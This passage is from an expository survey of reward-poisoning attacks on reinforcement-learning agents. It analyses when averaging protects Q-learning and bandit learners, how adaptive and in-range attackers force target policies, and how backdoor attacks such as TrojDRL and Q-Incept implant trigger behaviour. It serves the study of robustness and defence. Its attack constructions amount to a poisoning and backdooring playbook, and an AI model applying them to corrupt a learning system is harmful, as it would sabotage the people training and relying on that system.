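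An earlier version of the weak certificate appears in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019). Their attacker makes the same change every time the agent takes a given action in a given state. They measure the distance from the correct Q-table to the nearest table that would produce the target policy, then multiply it by 1 − γ. The result is the radius of a "robust region" around the true rewards, inside which the attacker cannot succeed. In the two-state task, lowering both Q-values for staying by 0.5 and raising both for moving by 0.5 produces a tie, so the distance is 0.5 and the radius is 0.05, the same as Δ₂. Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to attackers who watch the learner. A later chapter by Huang and Zhu, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives a similar guarantee for TD(λ), a method that estimates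 the value of a fixed policy, showing that the error is at most a constant times the size of the attack.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has two main conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n meets this requirement, but a constant rate, such as the 0.9 in their own experiments, does not.

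A constant learning rate doesn't always remove the protection, though. The real table still stays between the two imaginary ones, and in a task without randomness, such as the five-cell corridor, the imaginary learners still converge. In that case the agent is safe because every change is small, even though it hardly averages. If the rewards are random, the estimates keep fluctuating under a constant rate, and the proof no longer guarantees a final policy.

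### Why random noise cancels

The gap condition assumes that the attacker pushes every reward in the most harmful direction. If the changes are instead independent and average to zero, the mean rewards stay the same and Q-learning with shrinking learning rates still converges to the correct values.

This follows from a more general result in Maity and Mitra's *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024). They consider an attacker who corrupts each sample with a fixed probability and draws the false rewards from a fixed distribution for each state-action pair. Q-learning then converges to the correct Q-values for a different task, in which each reward is the mean of the rewards the learner receives for that pair. Their proof assumes every pair gets a new sample at every update.

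Noise still slows learning. If it doubles the variance of the rewards, the agent needs twice as many samples for the same accuracy. With a constant learning rate, some noise never averages out. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves an error of about 0.035 in the estimate at α = 0.01 and about 0.45 at α = 0.9, not counting noise from the values of later states.

An attacker who stays in range can't always add noise that averages zero, because a reward of 1 in a task that pays 0 or 1 can only go down. Suppose the attacker instead flips each reward with probability p, turning 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. A mean reward of μ becomes

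(1 − 2p) · μ + p

Flipping each reward at random with probability p scales all the mean rewards by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each, so their order doesn't change as long as p is below 0.5. If the attacker flips 40% of the rewards on the two roads at random, the means of 0.53 and 0.50 become 0.506 and 0.50, so the left road is still better. This attack mainly slows learning, because the difference is a fifth of what it was and the agent needs about 25 times as many samples to detect it. An attacker who alters only 2% of each road's samples, always in the harmful direction, changes the means to 0.51 and 0.52 and reverses the choice.

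### Why a constant shift usually changes nothing

If an attacker adds the same amount c to every reward in a task that never ends, every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every Q-value rises by 1, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can shift the Q-values by the maximum their theorem allows by adding Δ at every step. In an endless task, even this shift does not change the best policy.

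A shift can still make learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that standard methods performed much worse after one. The agent has to learn the same large offset separately for every estimate, and errors in the offset can hide the small differences between actions. In one example, an agent loops through three states and earns an average reward of 1 per step. The state values range from about 9 to 11 with γ = 0.9 and from about 99 to 101 with γ = 0.99, so the difference between the best and worst state stays at about 2 while the common part grows tenfold. Methods that subtracted a running estimate of the average reward, which removes most of the common part, were unaffected by the shift.

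The ranking of policies can change if some lead to longer episodes than others. Adding c to each of the next k rewards raises their discounted total by c · (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is larger when k is larger. In the corridor, each ordinary move has a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends at the goal. If an attacker adds 0.3 to every reward, each ordinary move gives 0.2 instead. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, walking back and forth forever gives a discounted total of 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.3 and ends the episode. The agent therefore learns to avoid the goal. Subtracting a constant can have the opposite effect. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole, subtracting 2 from every reward makes each step's reward −1, and the agent does best by dropping the pole as soon as possible.

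The gap condition already accounts for episodes of different lengths. The state at the end of an episode has a value of 0, which the attacker cannot change, so the same derivation applies.

### The bias that remains

Averaging removes noise because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the attacker always pushes in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and collecting more samples doesn't help. Suppose an action pays 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5, and the attacker changes 1% of its samples from 1 to 0:

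| Samples | Typical error from chance | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

After 100 samples, random variation causes more error than the corruption does, but after a million, almost all of the error comes from the attacker. With the two roads whose probabilities are 0.515 and 0.50, an agent with few samples might still choose correctly by chance after the 1% attack, while an agent with very many samples would almost always choose the wrong road.

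The range limit keeps this bias small, because when all samples must lie within a range of width 1, altering 1% of them can move their mean by at most 0.01. Maity and Mitra showed that without such a limit, an attacker can move the Q-values by any amount, even at a low corruption rate.

Some bias would remain even if the agent used a better method than averaging. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) proves that when honest rewards have limited variance but no fixed range, no learner can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √ε, however much data it has. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1. Honest rewards in such tasks are occasionally extreme, so the learner can't safely dismiss every extreme value as corruption.

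Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ by a large margin. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gaps ten times larger, which helps against an attacker with a fixed Δ. It doesn't help against an attacker limited only by the range of rewards, because R also becomes ten times larger. To protect against that attacker, the designer would have to make the gaps larger relative to the range.

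## When does averaging fail to protect a tabular learner?

The gap condition protects a learner as long as the attacker alters only a small fraction of the samples for each state-action pair. Limiting the fraction of all steps that the attacker can alter gives much less protection, because the learner chooses its own actions, and a few percent of all steps can include every sample of an action it rarely takes.

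### How 5% of steps can decide the outcome

Suppose a website shows each visitor either a red banner or a blue one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for blue. The learner keeps a plain average of its rewards for each banner. On 10% of steps it explores by picking a banner at random, and otherwise it shows the one with the higher average, so the banner with the lower average appears on about 5% of steps.

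If an attacker sets a random 5% of all rewards to 0, the averages become 0.76 and 0.57, so red still has the higher average. This agrees with the gap condition, which implies that in a one-step choice with rewards between 0 and 1, corrupting up to 10% of each banner's samples cannot reverse a gap of 0.2.

But suppose blue already has the higher average. Red now appears on only 5% of steps, so the attacker can set all of red's rewards to 0 by altering about 5% of all steps. The overall corruption rate is the same as before, but more training doesn't correct the mistake because every new sample of red is false. The learner's true average reward is 0.61, compared with 0.79 when it prefers red.

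The attacker can succeed with even less corruption. Setting slightly more than a quarter of red's rewards to 0 keeps their average below 0.6 and corrupts only about 1.3% of all steps.

Getting blue ahead in the first place is harder. While the learner prefers red, red appears on 95% of steps, so an attacker who spreads the corruption evenly over 5% of all steps can corrupt only about 5.3% of red's samples. Red's average stays near 0.76. To put blue ahead, the attacker has to concentrate the corruption in a short period.

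If red has n clean samples with an average of 0.8 and the next k rewards are all 0, the new average is 0.8n/(n + k). This falls below 0.6 once k is more than a third of n. After 10,000 clean steps, red has about 9,500 samples, so the attacker needs 3,167 zeros in a row. A learner with a constant learning rate is much easier to mislead:

| How the learner averages | Zeros in a row needed to bring 0.8 below 0.6 |
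|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.9 | 1 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 3 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 29 |
| Plain average, 100 samples so far | 34 |
| Plain average, 9,500 samples so far | 3,167 |

Over a long run, an attacker can defeat even the plain average with 9,500 samples by altering a small share of the rewards. Suppose training lasts 100,000 steps and the attack starts after the first 10,000. The reversal takes 3,167 altered rewards, and maintaining it for the remaining 87,000 or so steps takes about 1,100 more. The total is about 4.3% of all steps, less than the 5% that achieved nothing when the attacker chose steps at random.

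An attacker who is present from the first step can reverse the learner's preference from red to blue with almost no corruption. If the attacker sets every red reward to 0 from the beginning, blue moves ahead with its first positive reward. Averaging over a long history therefore protects the learner only if most of that history is clean.

The attacker could instead raise blue's rewards. This takes few changes while blue is rarely shown, but if it works, the learner starts to show blue on 95% of steps. To keep blue's average above 0.8, the attacker would then have to set about half of blue's rewards to 1 for the rest of training. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, prefer lowering the rewards of unwanted actions for the same reason.

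### Learners that explore less over time

If the learner explores at a fixed rate, the attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as training continues. Many learners explore less as they gain experience, so the attack requires less tampering over time.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues proved this for no-regret learners. Their attacker lowers only the rewards for unwanted actions, until the target policy is best by a fixed margin. Each departure from that policy then adds to the learner's shortfall in the poisoned task, so a no-regret learner must depart less and less often. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs. For example, if the number of departures grows with the square root of the number of steps, a learner that departs 1,000 times in the first 10,000 steps will have departed 10,000 times after a million. The share of steps on which the attacker acts falls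 from 10% to 1%.

A learner that finds the best policy faster takes less corruption to mislead, because it also settles on the attacker's policy faster. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues describe this as the learner's efficiency backfiring.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues also tested the attack on UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, in a task with four states. The average change to the reward per step fell over time, as predicted. They compared this attack with one that minimised the overall change to the reward function. The second attack could work with much smaller changes against an agent that plans from a finished reward function, but it also changed the rewards for target actions. Against a learning agent, the total change it made kept growing in proportion to the length of training.

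Averaging may fail even when an attacker alters very few rewards. In one of Jun and colleagues' simulations, a learner chose between two actions whose average rewards differed by 0.1, and explored with probability 1/t at step t. The attacker did not know the averages. Whenever the learner tried the better action, the attacker subtracted just enough from the reward to keep that action's average below the other's by a safety margin. The learner took the worse action on 9,994 of 10,000 steps, compared with 6 steps when there was no attack. Because the learner under attack tried the better action only about six times, the attacker had to alter only about six rewards, or 0.06% of all steps. Jun and colleagues proved that in this setting the total corruption grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

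They also attacked UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions with fewer samples. Under attack, the learner took the worse action on all but two of ten million steps. The attacker never alters an action's first sample, so it needed to corrupt only one reward.

But that reward must have been extreme. After ten million steps, the bonus for an action with two samples is about 8.5 times the standard deviation of the rewards. The average of those two samples has to be at least that far below the other action's average, so the corrupted reward must be roughly 17 standard deviations below that average. A check for unusual values would find it immediately. Jun and colleagues put no limit on how much a reward could be changed, and say that bounded rewards would need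 a new analysis.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB is easier to exploit than algorithms that make random choices. A learner that explores at random keeps returning to the penalised action, whereas UCB can go a very long time without trying it. The paper also proves a lower limit on the total corruption needed to control UCB and describes an attack that comes close to that limit.

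### Attacks that adapt to the learner

In tasks with many states, the learner may rarely visit the ones where the attacker wants to change its behaviour, but an adaptive attacker can lead it there. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps the attacker in their five-cell corridor, where the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end but walk right everywhere else.

They calculated or simulated three thresholds for the per-step bound Δ. Below 0.0069, no attack can enforce the target policy in the long run. Above 0.132, a simple non-adaptive attack is guaranteed to work. At 1, their hand-built adaptive attack can make every change at full size. They then counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent's Q-table did not yet produce the target policy:

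| Attack | Δ | Average steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, built by hand | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, best found | 1 | 13 |

Zhang and colleagues found the best attack by using deep reinforcement learning to improve the hand-built one. The larger Δ doesn't explain the whole difference between the attacks, because even the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly as Δ increased.

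The layout of the corridor explains most of it. The agent starts in the cell next to the goal, and once it has learned to walk right, it moves left only when it explores. It explores on 10% of steps and goes left on half of those. On average, it needs 20 steps to get one cell to the left of its start, 420 to get two cells and about 8,000 to reach the left end. Under the non-adaptive attack, it probably spent most of the 9,430 steps without visiting the one cell where its behaviour still had to change.

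The adaptive attacker first makes moving left look better in every cell, so the agent walks to the left-hand end. The attacker then teaches the agent to walk into the wall there. Finally, it makes moving right look better again in the other cells, starting with those farthest from the agent's starting point.

Each extra cell in a corridor makes a non-adaptive attack take about 19 times longer. In tests on corridors of 3 to 12 cells, the time needed by the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with the number of cells, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. The adaptive attack is guaranteed to be fast only if the attacker wants to control just a few states. In the corridor, each additional target state multiplies part of the theoretical limit on how long the attack takes by 20.

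Leading the agent to the right states also mattered in a 10 × 10 grid. When Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker from scratch, it never taught the agent all the target actions, probably because it didn't find the rarely visited states. For the harder of two target policies, the hand-built attack succeeded in about 1,000 steps, and an attacker trained starting from the hand-built attack needed about 500.

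### What the corridor experiment leaves open

The victim in all these tests had a learning rate of 0.9, so it barely averaged. The hand-built attack relies on this. It calculates how far an estimate must move to change the agent's preference, then divides by the learning rate to find the required change in reward. To move an estimate by 0.9 in one update, the attack must change the reward by 1 if the learning rate is 0.9, by 9 if it is 0.1 and by 90 if it is 0.01. An attacker limited to Δ = 1 would have to lead a slower learner back to the same state many times. We can therefore infer little from the figures of 30 and 13 steps about learners that average over many samples.

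When Δ was 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones, even against this fast learner. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but the values in the corridor may explain it. The final move earns 0.9, which is 1 for the goal minus 0.1 for the move. Suppose the attacker changes every reward by 0.1 in whichever direction makes moving left look better. In the cell next to the goal, moving right is still worth 0.8, while moving left is worth at most 0.65. A constant change of this size can't lead the agent away from a goal it has already found. The attacker could vary the changes over time, but this would shift an estimate by at most an extra 0.09 per update.

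All the attacks eventually succeeded at Δ = 0.1, which is below the 0.132 threshold. Exceeding the threshold guarantees success but isn't necessary for it.

The corrupted rewards also fell outside the range of clean rewards. An ordinary move earns the lowest clean reward, −0.1, so any penalty pushes its reward below that range. With Δ = 0.2, the non-adaptive attack gives most unwanted moves a reward of −0.3. Zhang and colleagues don't report the adaptive attack's rewards with Δ = 1, but they limited only the size of each change, not the resulting reward. To stay in range, an attacker would have to raise the rewards for wanted moves or lower the reward for reaching the goal, and in some tasks that is not enough to produce the target policy.

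The attacker also knew the agent's Q-table and the layout of the corridor. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker has to know only which states can follow each action, and it estimates the rest from the agent's experience during training. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked in a maze, but it also changed the next state that the agent recorded, so its success can't be credited to reward poisoning alone.

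### Attacking the reward at the goal

An attacker with no knowledge of the learner can still concentrate the corruption if only a few steps give a reward. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, tested this on 50 random 20 × 20 grids with obstacles. The goals gave rewards of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and all other steps gave 0. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker changed the sign of the reward with a fixed probability. The agent needed at least 20 steps to reach a goal, so changing every goal reward would alter at most 5% of all steps, but those steps provide all the information about where the goals are.

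The learner was SARSA, a tabular method that resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next. Its learning rate was 0.125, which is roughly equivalent to taking a plain average of 15 samples. In the main tests, the agent trained for 1,000 episodes before the attack began.

When the attacker flipped 30% of goal rewards, every agent's performance dropped within a few episodes. Agents that explored little partly recovered, but none returned to their earlier level. Agents that used softmax, which chooses actions with probabilities based on their estimated values, did not recover at all. When the attacker flipped more than 40%, all the agents failed at the task.

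A plain average would have withstood more corruption. Flipping 40% of the rewards at a goal worth 1 gives an average of 0.2, which is still better than the 0 for wandering. With a learning rate of 0.125, though, a short run of flipped rewards can do lasting damage. If 30% of rewards are flipped, the estimate for the final move into the goal fluctuates around 0.4, and three flips in a row from that level make it negative. The agent then has reason to avoid that move, so, as in the banner example, it collects fewer of the correct rewards that would repair the estimate.

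This also helps explain why frequent attacks needed fewer corrupted rewards in total. At a 30% attack rate, ruining the most exploratory agents took more than 1,000 corrupted rewards. At 70%, it took fewer than 400 for agents that still followed a learned policy, and about half as many when the attacker changed every goal reward. The counts cover partly different groups of agents, but the pattern is plausible because correct rewards between attacks undo some of the damage, and once the agent stops reaching the goal, the attacker has no goal rewards left to change.

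Majadas and colleagues then attacked an agent from the start of training, when it explored on every step, and gradually reduced its exploration to zero over 5,000 episodes. When the attack flipped fewer than 30% of goal rewards, the agent took only a few more steps than the best route requires. At 30% or 40%, its policy got worse as exploration declined, and at 50% or more, its policy was poor throughout.

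They recommend this gradual approach and conclude that agents with low exploration rates are more robust. The second conclusion depends on the attacker. Their attacker corrupts a random share of goal rewards after the agent has learned a good route, and an agent that mostly follows that route keeps collecting correct rewards. But in the banner example, low exploration helps the attacker once blue is ahead. If the learner explored on 1% of steps instead of 10%, the attacker could maintain the reversal with a tenth of the corruption.

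The corrupted rewards in the grid were also out of range. The clean task never gives a negative reward, so a range check would catch every attack. An attacker who stayed in range could at most replace goal rewards with 0. Unless the attacker replaced all of them, the average reward at the goal would remain positive, and the agent would still have a reason to go there.

### Newer tests

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* compares its own method with standard bandit and tabular learners. In the bandit tests, learners chose among five actions for 500 steps, and the attacker corrupted a random 40% of steps. The table shows how much reward two standard algorithms lost compared with always taking the best action. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. The random attack changed each action's reward by a fixed amount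 drawn at random.

| Attack | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16 |
| Random | 34 | 38 |
| Trained, non-adaptive | 94 | 88 |
| Trained, adaptive | 104 | 104 |

The trained attackers were trained against Thompson sampling, and they did much more harm than the random changes. Adapting added little, and the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the adaptive attack extend more than 25 points in either direction. A bandit has only one state, so an adaptive attacker can't lead the learner somewhere else, which was its main advantage in the corridor. The attacker could shift an action's rewards by as much as 3, although the true averages all lay between 0 and 1.

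Q-learning held up much better on a 5 × 5 grid, where one goal gave a reward of 2 for each step the agent spent there and another gave 1. Corrupting 10% or 20% of steps had little effect. At 40%, an attack trained against Q-learning made no measurable difference, but the most harmful attack, trained against a different learner, reduced the average total reward from about 226 to 198.

The attacker could change a reward by at most 1. Because the experiment selected the corrupted steps at random, the attacker could reach only about 40% of the samples for any state-action pair. Over many samples, the average reward therefore stays at 1.6 or more for the better goal and at 1.4 or less for the other. The better goal still has the higher average, even though some of the corrupted rewards, which ranged from −1 to 3, were outside the clean range of 0 to 2.

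## Can an attacker who stays in range force any behaviour?

If episodes have a fixed length, an attacker who can alter every reward throughout training can force any behaviour without leaving the normal reward range. The attacker gives the highest reward in that range for each target action and the lowest for every other action. An agent that departs from the target policy loses R on that step and can't make up the loss later, because the target policy already earns the maximum on every step.

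Few attackers have that much control. Some can alter only certain rewards, and others can't tamper with almost every step. Under either restriction, an attacker who stays within the reward range can't force every behaviour.

### When later rewards are out of reach

In the single-choice task of Rathbun and colleagues, the target action ends the episode, while the other action earns 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of

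γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The attacker wants the agent to end the episode whenever it sees the trigger, and may alter rewards only where the trigger is present. In this task, that means only the reward for the choice itself. The other action's immediate reward is already 0, so all the attacker can do is raise the target action's reward to 1, which is no match for 99.

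The attack would work only if γ/(1 − γ) were less than 1, which requires γ to be below 0.5. An agent with such a low γ gives more weight to the next reward than to all later rewards combined, which would make it useless for most long tasks.

If the attacker could also set the later rewards to 0, the target action would be worth 1 and the alternative would be worth 0. But the agent would learn that the good outcome is worthless even when the trigger is absent. Its normal performance would suffer, and the developers would probably notice.

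An attacker who controls every reward may still be unable to make an agent choose an action that ends the episode. Suppose all rewards in a task lie between 0.5 and 1, and the attacker must stay within that range. With γ = 0.99, an agent that continues forever collects a discounted total of at least 50, while one that ends the episode immediately gets at most 1. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that a similar effect helped protect one of their test tasks, a simplified driving problem in which all rewards are positive and a crash ends the episode.

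### Why some behaviour can't be forced cheaply

An attacker who can alter every reward may still want to keep the total corruption, C, low. Rangi and colleagues studied this problem in tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, where the agent trains for T episodes of H steps each. They let the attacker alter a reward only when the learner deviates from the target policy, because altering the rewards for target actions too would make C grow in proportion to T.

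Under this rule, they proved that for some tasks and target policies, no in-range change to the rewards can succeed, even if the attacker knows the task completely. Their example has the same states and actions as the two-state task of Ma and colleagues, but each episode lasts two steps, without discounting. Staying gives an average reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, while moving gives 1 from either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay.

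The harshest attack the rule allows is to lower the reward for every move to 0. For an agent that starts in A, the expected totals are:

| Plan | Clean total | Total under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay, move | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Move, stay | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Move, move | 2 | 0 |

The attack turns moving twice from the best plan into the worst, but the agent still does better by moving to B and staying there than by staying in A. By moving, it gives up the 0.25 it would have earned in A on the first step, but it earns 0.35 more on the second. To cancel this advantage, the attacker would have to give the move a negative reward, and the lowest allowed reward is 0.

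The problem arises only in tasks with more than one step. If the agent made a single choice, the attacker could set the reward for every other action to 0, and the target action would have the highest average reward as long as that average was above 0. With more steps, departing from the target policy can also lead the agent to a better state, and the attacker has to outweigh all the reward the agent could gain from there.

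The theorem says that such tasks exist, not that all tasks are like this. If staying in A paid 0.35 on average, staying twice would earn 0.7 and the same attack would succeed. Even in the original example, the attacker can win if we relax one restriction at a time:

| What the attacker may also do | Attack, for an agent that starts in A | Staying twice | Best other plan | Growth of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
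| Give rewards below 0 | Moving pays −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | slower than T |
| Alter rewards for target actions | Moving pays 0, staying in A pays 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.6 | in proportion to T |
| Override the agent's actions | An agent that chooses to move stays instead and gets 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | slower than T |

The attack in the middle row stays in range and changes only rewards. It adds an average of 0.06 to each reward for staying in A, but must do so on both steps of every episode the agent spends there, so C comes to about 2,400 over 20,000 such episodes. That might be too much for an attacker who has to fake user feedback one click at a time, but the theorem gives little protection against someone who supplies the simulator.

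### Large penalties and overridden actions

Rangi and colleagues proved that an attacker can always force the target policy by changing rewards alone if there is no limit on the size of rewards. Against a learner whose total shortfall grows no faster than about √T, the corruption needed, C, also grows roughly as √T. Attacking a training run with 100 times as many episodes therefore takes only about ten times as much corruption. The attacker doesn't need to know the task beforehand, only limits on its average rewards.

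The attack replaces the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. If k steps remain after the current one, the new reward is roughly

(target action's mean reward) − m − k · (highest mean reward − lowest mean reward)

where m is a safety margin. The last term cancels the most the agent could gain on later steps by departing now. Suppose mean rewards run from 0 to 1, the target action pays 0.5 on average, m is 0.1 and nine steps remain. The learner then gets a reward of −8.6. With 99 steps remaining, it would get −98.6. The penalty needed in the worst case grows with the length of the task, while the normal range of rewards stays the same. A range limit therefore tends to hinder attackers more in long tasks than in short ones.

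An attacker who can also override actions doesn't need large penalties. In another attack that Rangi and colleagues designed, whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner doesn't know about the substitution, so its chosen action appears to lead to the same next state as the target action would have, but with no reward. Departing from the target policy can no longer lead to better states, so a reward of 0 is enough of a penalty, provided target actions have a positive average reward.

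This attack needs no knowledge of the task and works in every task with such rewards. The total change to rewards and the number of overridden actions both grow roughly as √T. Rangi and colleagues also showed that no attack for which these totals grow more slowly can work against every efficient learner, because an existing robust algorithm would withstand it.

In the two-step example, an attacker who overrides actions without altering rewards can make staying look as good as moving, but not better. If the agent chooses to move and the attacker makes it stay, the agent earns the same as if it had chosen to stay.

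Overriding the agent's actions also fails if the learner knows which action took effect. During training, TrojDRL, the early backdoor attack, sometimes forces the agent to take the target action and records that action correctly. In the single-choice task, this gives the agent more experience of ending the episode, but the two actions are still worth 1 and 99.

Q-Incept, the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, instead falsifies the agent's stored experience. The agent takes the good action and reaches the state where every step gives a reward of 1. The attacker then edits the stored experience to show the trigger, the target action and an immediate reward of 1. The agent then learns a value of 1 + 99 = 100 for the target action, while the good action is still worth 99.

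Rathbun and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this attack makes the target action best in every state that carries the trigger, in any task, while every reward stays in range. The best policy for states without the trigger doesn't change. The proof assumes that the attacker can always identify the best action, whereas Q-Incept has to estimate it. It also assumes access to stored actions, which an attacker who controls only the reward signal doesn't have.

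### Testing whether a task is vulnerable

Rangi and colleagues' example proves that some targets are out of reach, but it doesn't show how to check a particular task. One way is to treat the attack as an optimisation problem. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), like Ma and colleagues, finds the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy best by a chosen margin. That change may alter the rewards for target actions, which requires a lot of corruption from an online attacker.

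Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore keep the rewards for target behaviour fixed and calculate the largest margin the attacker can create. Their result applies to linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a task in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a linear one, a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), describes each state-action pair, and the mean reward at step h is a weighted sum of those numbers:

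r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

The numbers are called features, and θ_h is the list of weights. The probabilities of the next state are also weighted sums of the features, so Q-values are too. An ordinary table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

Shared features limit what the attacker can do. Suppose two target actions, in different states, have Q-values of 2 and 4, and the features of some other action lie halfway between theirs. That action must have a Q-value of 3. If it is available in the state where the target action is worth 2, the agent will prefer it to the target action. The attacker can't lower its value without changing the value of a target action. If the Q-values were stored in a table, the attacker could lower that action's reward separately.

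Let θ† be the weights of the poisoned rewards, Q† the Q-values they produce and π†(s) the target action in state s. The attacker looks for the weights that give the largest possible margin m, subject to three constraints. The first is that in every state the target policy visits, and for every other action a,

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + m

This makes the target action better than any alternative by at least m. In the same states, the mean reward for the target action must stay as it was:

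φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h

The attacker then pays nothing as long as the learner follows the target policy. The last constraint limits the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector:

‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

Each φ(s, a) has length at most 1, so this keeps every poisoned reward between −√d and √d. It stops the attacker from using unlimited penalties but allows rewards outside the normal range of 0 to 1.

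If the largest m is positive, an attack needing little total corruption exists, because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, and a no-regret learner does so less and less often. The margin limits these departures, since each episode with one adds at least m to the learner's expected shortfall in the poisoned task. For example, if a learner's total shortfall after a million episodes is 1,000 and m is 0.1, it departed in at most about 10,000 episodes, or 1%. With m = 0.01, the limit is 10%.

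If the largest m is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task intrinsically robust. At zero, the target action can only tie with an alternative. When the largest m is negative, they proved that no attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than T can force the target policy on a slightly altered version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear tasks. The proof required this version, which keeps its estimates closer to zero and learns more slowly.

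A task can count as "robust" even if an attack that uses little corruption defeats some learners. The definition of a vulnerable task requires such an attack to work against every no-regret learner, so one learner that resists is enough to make the task robust. An attacker who can let C grow in proportion to T might defeat LSVI-UCB too.

### What the margin depends on

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a margin of −0.1 for Rangi and colleagues' two-step example. This is 0.5 for staying in A twice minus 0.6 for moving to B and staying there. The figure depends on two assumptions.

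The constraint on the weights doesn't guarantee that poisoned rewards stay between 0 and 1. The example has four state-action pairs, so d is 4 and the constraint allows a weight vector with a norm of up to 2. The attacker can therefore set the reward for moving to −0.2, which raises the margin to 0.1. To test for an in-range attack, we have to add the range as a separate constraint.

The other assumption is that some episodes start in B. If they all start in A, an agent that follows the target policy never visits B. The attacker can then set the reward for staying in B to 0, and needs to do so only on the rare occasions when the agent strays there. This raises the margin to 0.25 and keeps every reward in range. Rangi and colleagues' rule still forbids the change, because staying is also the target action in B.

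An attacker may also succeed by pursuing a less specific goal. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their test to an attacker who would accept any of several policies, as long as they all visit the same states. In the two-step example, suppose episodes start in both states and the attacker only cares that the agent stays on the last step. The attacker can leave the first step's reward for moving at 1 and lower the last step's reward for moving to 0. The agent then moves on the first step and stays on the last. If the attacker also lowers the first step's reward for staying to 0, the margin is 0.25. This attack takes little corruption, whereas forcing the agent to stay on both steps would take too much.

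These calculations assume that the attacker knows the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who knows the features but not the rewards or transition probabilities, and it keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy, altering the rewards for target actions if necessary, and records the true rewards to estimate how large a penalty each departure from the policy needs. After that, it mostly penalises departures, but also makes some temporary adjustments to the rewards for target actions.

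Under a long list of conditions, including a particular type of learner, the corruption an attacker needs (C) grows at most roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, this limit is only about 32 times as high. An in-range attack can therefore require little corruption per episode over a long training run, even if the attacker has to learn about the task during training, but the guarantee applies only when those conditions hold.

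### Tests on simulated control tasks

Few practical tasks are exactly linear. To test their theory, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear, then calculated the margin from those features. They used three standard control problems and obtained each target policy by training an agent on different rewards:

- In Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with legs should run forwards, and the attacker wants it to run backwards.
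- In MountainCar, a car should climb one hill, and the attacker wants it to climb the opposite one.
- In Pendulum, the agent should balance a pendulum upright, and the attacker wants it held out sideways at 90 degrees.

The networks learned slightly different features in each run, so the same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. For each task, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues collected 100 vulnerable versions and 100 robust ones and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

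They checked two predictions. In vulnerable versions, total corruption should grow more slowly as training goes on, and the learner should end up with the target behaviour. In robust versions, neither should happen. To test for slowing growth, they fitted a straight line to total corruption early in training and checked whether later totals fell below that line. The table shows how often each prediction was correct.

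| Task | Vulnerable: growth slowed | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Robust: growth did not slow | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were correct in 97–100% of vulnerable cases and 88–95% of robust ones. Results were similar on FrozenLake, a small grid task that an ordinary table can represent.

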